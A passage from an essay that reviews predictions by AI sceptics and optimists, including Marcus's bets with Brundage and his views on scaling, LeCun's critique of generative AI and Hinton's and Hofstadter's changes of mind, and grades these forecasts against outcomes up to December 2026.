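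This is one person's judgement, and the author acknowledged that more effort could have improved the models' performance. But a model could score well on a benchmark without producing work that someone who does the job would use, or the reverse. Melanie Mitchell's warning about the names people give to tests also applies here.

Taste and long-range planning are also much more demanding tests than the kind Marcus and Davis used in 2020, such as whether GPT-3 knew that grape juice is safe to drink.

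### Marcus's wall and his bets

Marcus made his best-known argument against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He pointed out that OpenAI's scaling laws measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that the laws were only observed trends, which might stop. He cited research at DeepMind and Google in which larger models had improved little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning or common sense, and concluded that "we may already be running into scaling limits".

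Marcus proposed bringing back symbolic rules. In algebra, a rule such as *x* = *y* + 2 works for every value of *y*, including ones nobody has tried before. He thought neural networks were good at cases that fell between the examples they had seen but poor at cases outside that range. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built on symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

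GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's 2022 essay and was much better than GPT-3, as a reader told him. Marcus replied in 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, that progress does not mean progress in all directions and that he would raise the same concerns again. He told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a fair summary of part of the essay, but only the arrival of AGI by scaling alone could refute that part. The essay also claimed that reasoning and common sense were already close to a limit, which is much easier to refute because better reasoning in the next few models counts against it.

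Marcus has been unusually willing to bet on his views. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's view that AGI would arrive by 2029. After Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk accepted neither bet, and Marcus would have won the second.

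He did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. follow a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
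6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

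Only seven of the tasks are outside the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel group, so Brundage needs at least one from that group even if AI can do all the others. That probably explains why, in January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the tasks Marcus had proposed before 2030. The bet was still open in December 2026. Recent results make the tenth task look feasible, and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games is encouraging for the fourth, though those games are much smaller than commercial ones. The ninth may depend on whether the judges accept mathematics as science and on how much a person helped.

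Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that it did not mean AGI had arrived. He stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude for months. The proof ran to some 250,000 pages, and the method relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which did not lead to much else.

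He is right that mathematics is unusually easy to check. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, translates and answers medical questions, so the comparison holds only if the methods behind the proof improve nothing else. His point about human guidance soon looked weaker. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then checked and simplified the work.

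Marcus had been less definite in October, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not described its procedure, failure rate or training. His complaint was reasonable and much like the one he made in 2020 about access to GPT-3.

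Marcus has also written a great deal about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that companies with similar methods would end up in a price war and struggle to make a profit. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, he wrote that the AI bubble seemed to have burst (Marcus, 2026). The 2023 warning has proved fairly accurate, but it is weak evidence about AGI, since a technology can work well and still lose money for its investors.

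### LeCun, Bender and Mitchell

In 2024 LeCun advised anyone interested in human-level AI to "abandon the idea of generative AI". *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives his reasons. Predicting the next word is feasible because a vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to represent all the ways a video might continue. As a camera pans round a room, a program might predict more wall, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. His group spent about ten years on models that predicted every pixel, but these failed to learn good representations. The group had better results with models that predict a summary of what comes next and ignore unpredictable detail.

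LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start AMI Labs, a company that would pursue this idea. AMI Labs aims to build systems with the four abilities he had said language models lack. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, co-founded Nabla, whose medical test of GPT-3 LeCun had cited in 2020.

LeCun made a testable claim in the interview when Fridman asked whether planning at several levels of detail could emerge without special design. He said no, "you will have to build a specific architecture". Agents built from a language model and a harness complete two-day software projects by breaking them into parts, working on each part and revising the plan. This is evidence against his claim for work on a computer, but it doesn't settle the matter for physical tasks, which he also had in mind. He noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about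 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go. Language models have not been shown to learn physical skills so quickly.

Emily Bender's later arguments are even harder to test against new models. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "AI" as a marketing term. They argue that people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it both feed the same hype, which helps companies replace workers, watch people and cut public services. Readers can check many of their claims about particular products and employers, but Bender and Hanna reject the idea of AGI and so make no testable forecast of its arrival.

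In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer took a milder position than Bender, suggesting that language models may have a kind of understanding unlike ours and calling for research on what each kind does well. Mitchell later did research of this sort by testing models on altered analogy puzzles.

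### Hinton, Hofstadter and Knuth

Geoffrey Hinton never shared the sceptics' doubts about the method, though he is often described as a convert. Nautilus quotes him as saying in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". He did change his mind about how soon AI would become smarter than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. That month he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

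Douglas Hofstadter reversed his position more strikingly. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because it answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date in October 2016. Kevin Lacker had found the same fault two years earlier, and Arram Sabeti had shown that a different prompt could largely fix it. In an interview a year after that article, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse people. He still criticised their output, complaining in *The Atlantic* that summer about how badly GPT-4 had imitated his writing.

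After Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

An expert's change of mind shows how far events differed from their expectations, but the new opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, according to Nautilus, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

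### Forecasts that could fail

Some of the best-known sceptical claims could not be refuted by any result. The psychologist Steven Pinker made one in a 2022 exchange with Aaronson. Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, a testable prediction that has not held up well. He added that even if they did, it would not show that the models were approaching AGI, because he considers "general intelligence" a meaningless idea. He thinks there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. He may be right, but then no model could count as evidence that AGI is near, whatever it could do.

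Hinton's optimistic remark that deep learning would do everything has the same fault, since it gives no date and so can always come true later. Altman did better in 2021 by giving a date. He wrote that within five years programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they now do both. He also said that these programs would be able to think, and people still disagree about whether they can.

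In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress, offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. By February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance.

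*2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts from both sides. In the table below, the 2025 forecasts from Aidan McLau and Marcus come from that page:

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3, within months | Andy Jones, 2020 | Wrong |
| Programs that read legal documents and give medical advice, within five years | Altman, 2021 | Right |
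| At most one of the listed milestones before 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | 8% chance in February 2025 |
| AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Musk, 2024 | Wrong |
| 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | McLau | Did not happen; OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| No system does more than four of the ten Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | Marcus, 2025 | Probably right, though no panel judged it |
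| AI does fewer than eight of the ten by the end of 2027 | Marcus, 2024 | Open |

Marcus has also made forecasts for 2029, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. He expects driverless taxis to be common but available in fewer than half of the world's major cities, which anyone will be able to check. He also expects "pure" language models to still make stupid errors, though other designs may do better. This second forecast is harder to disprove than it seems, because Marcus already counts the leading systems as hybrids, so their successes need not count against it.

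The optimists' forecasts with deadlines have a poor record overall. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent ones, of which five had come due by August. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The failures include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about AI smarter than any human. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the most widely publicised predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

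People without a company to promote have made the opposite mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.
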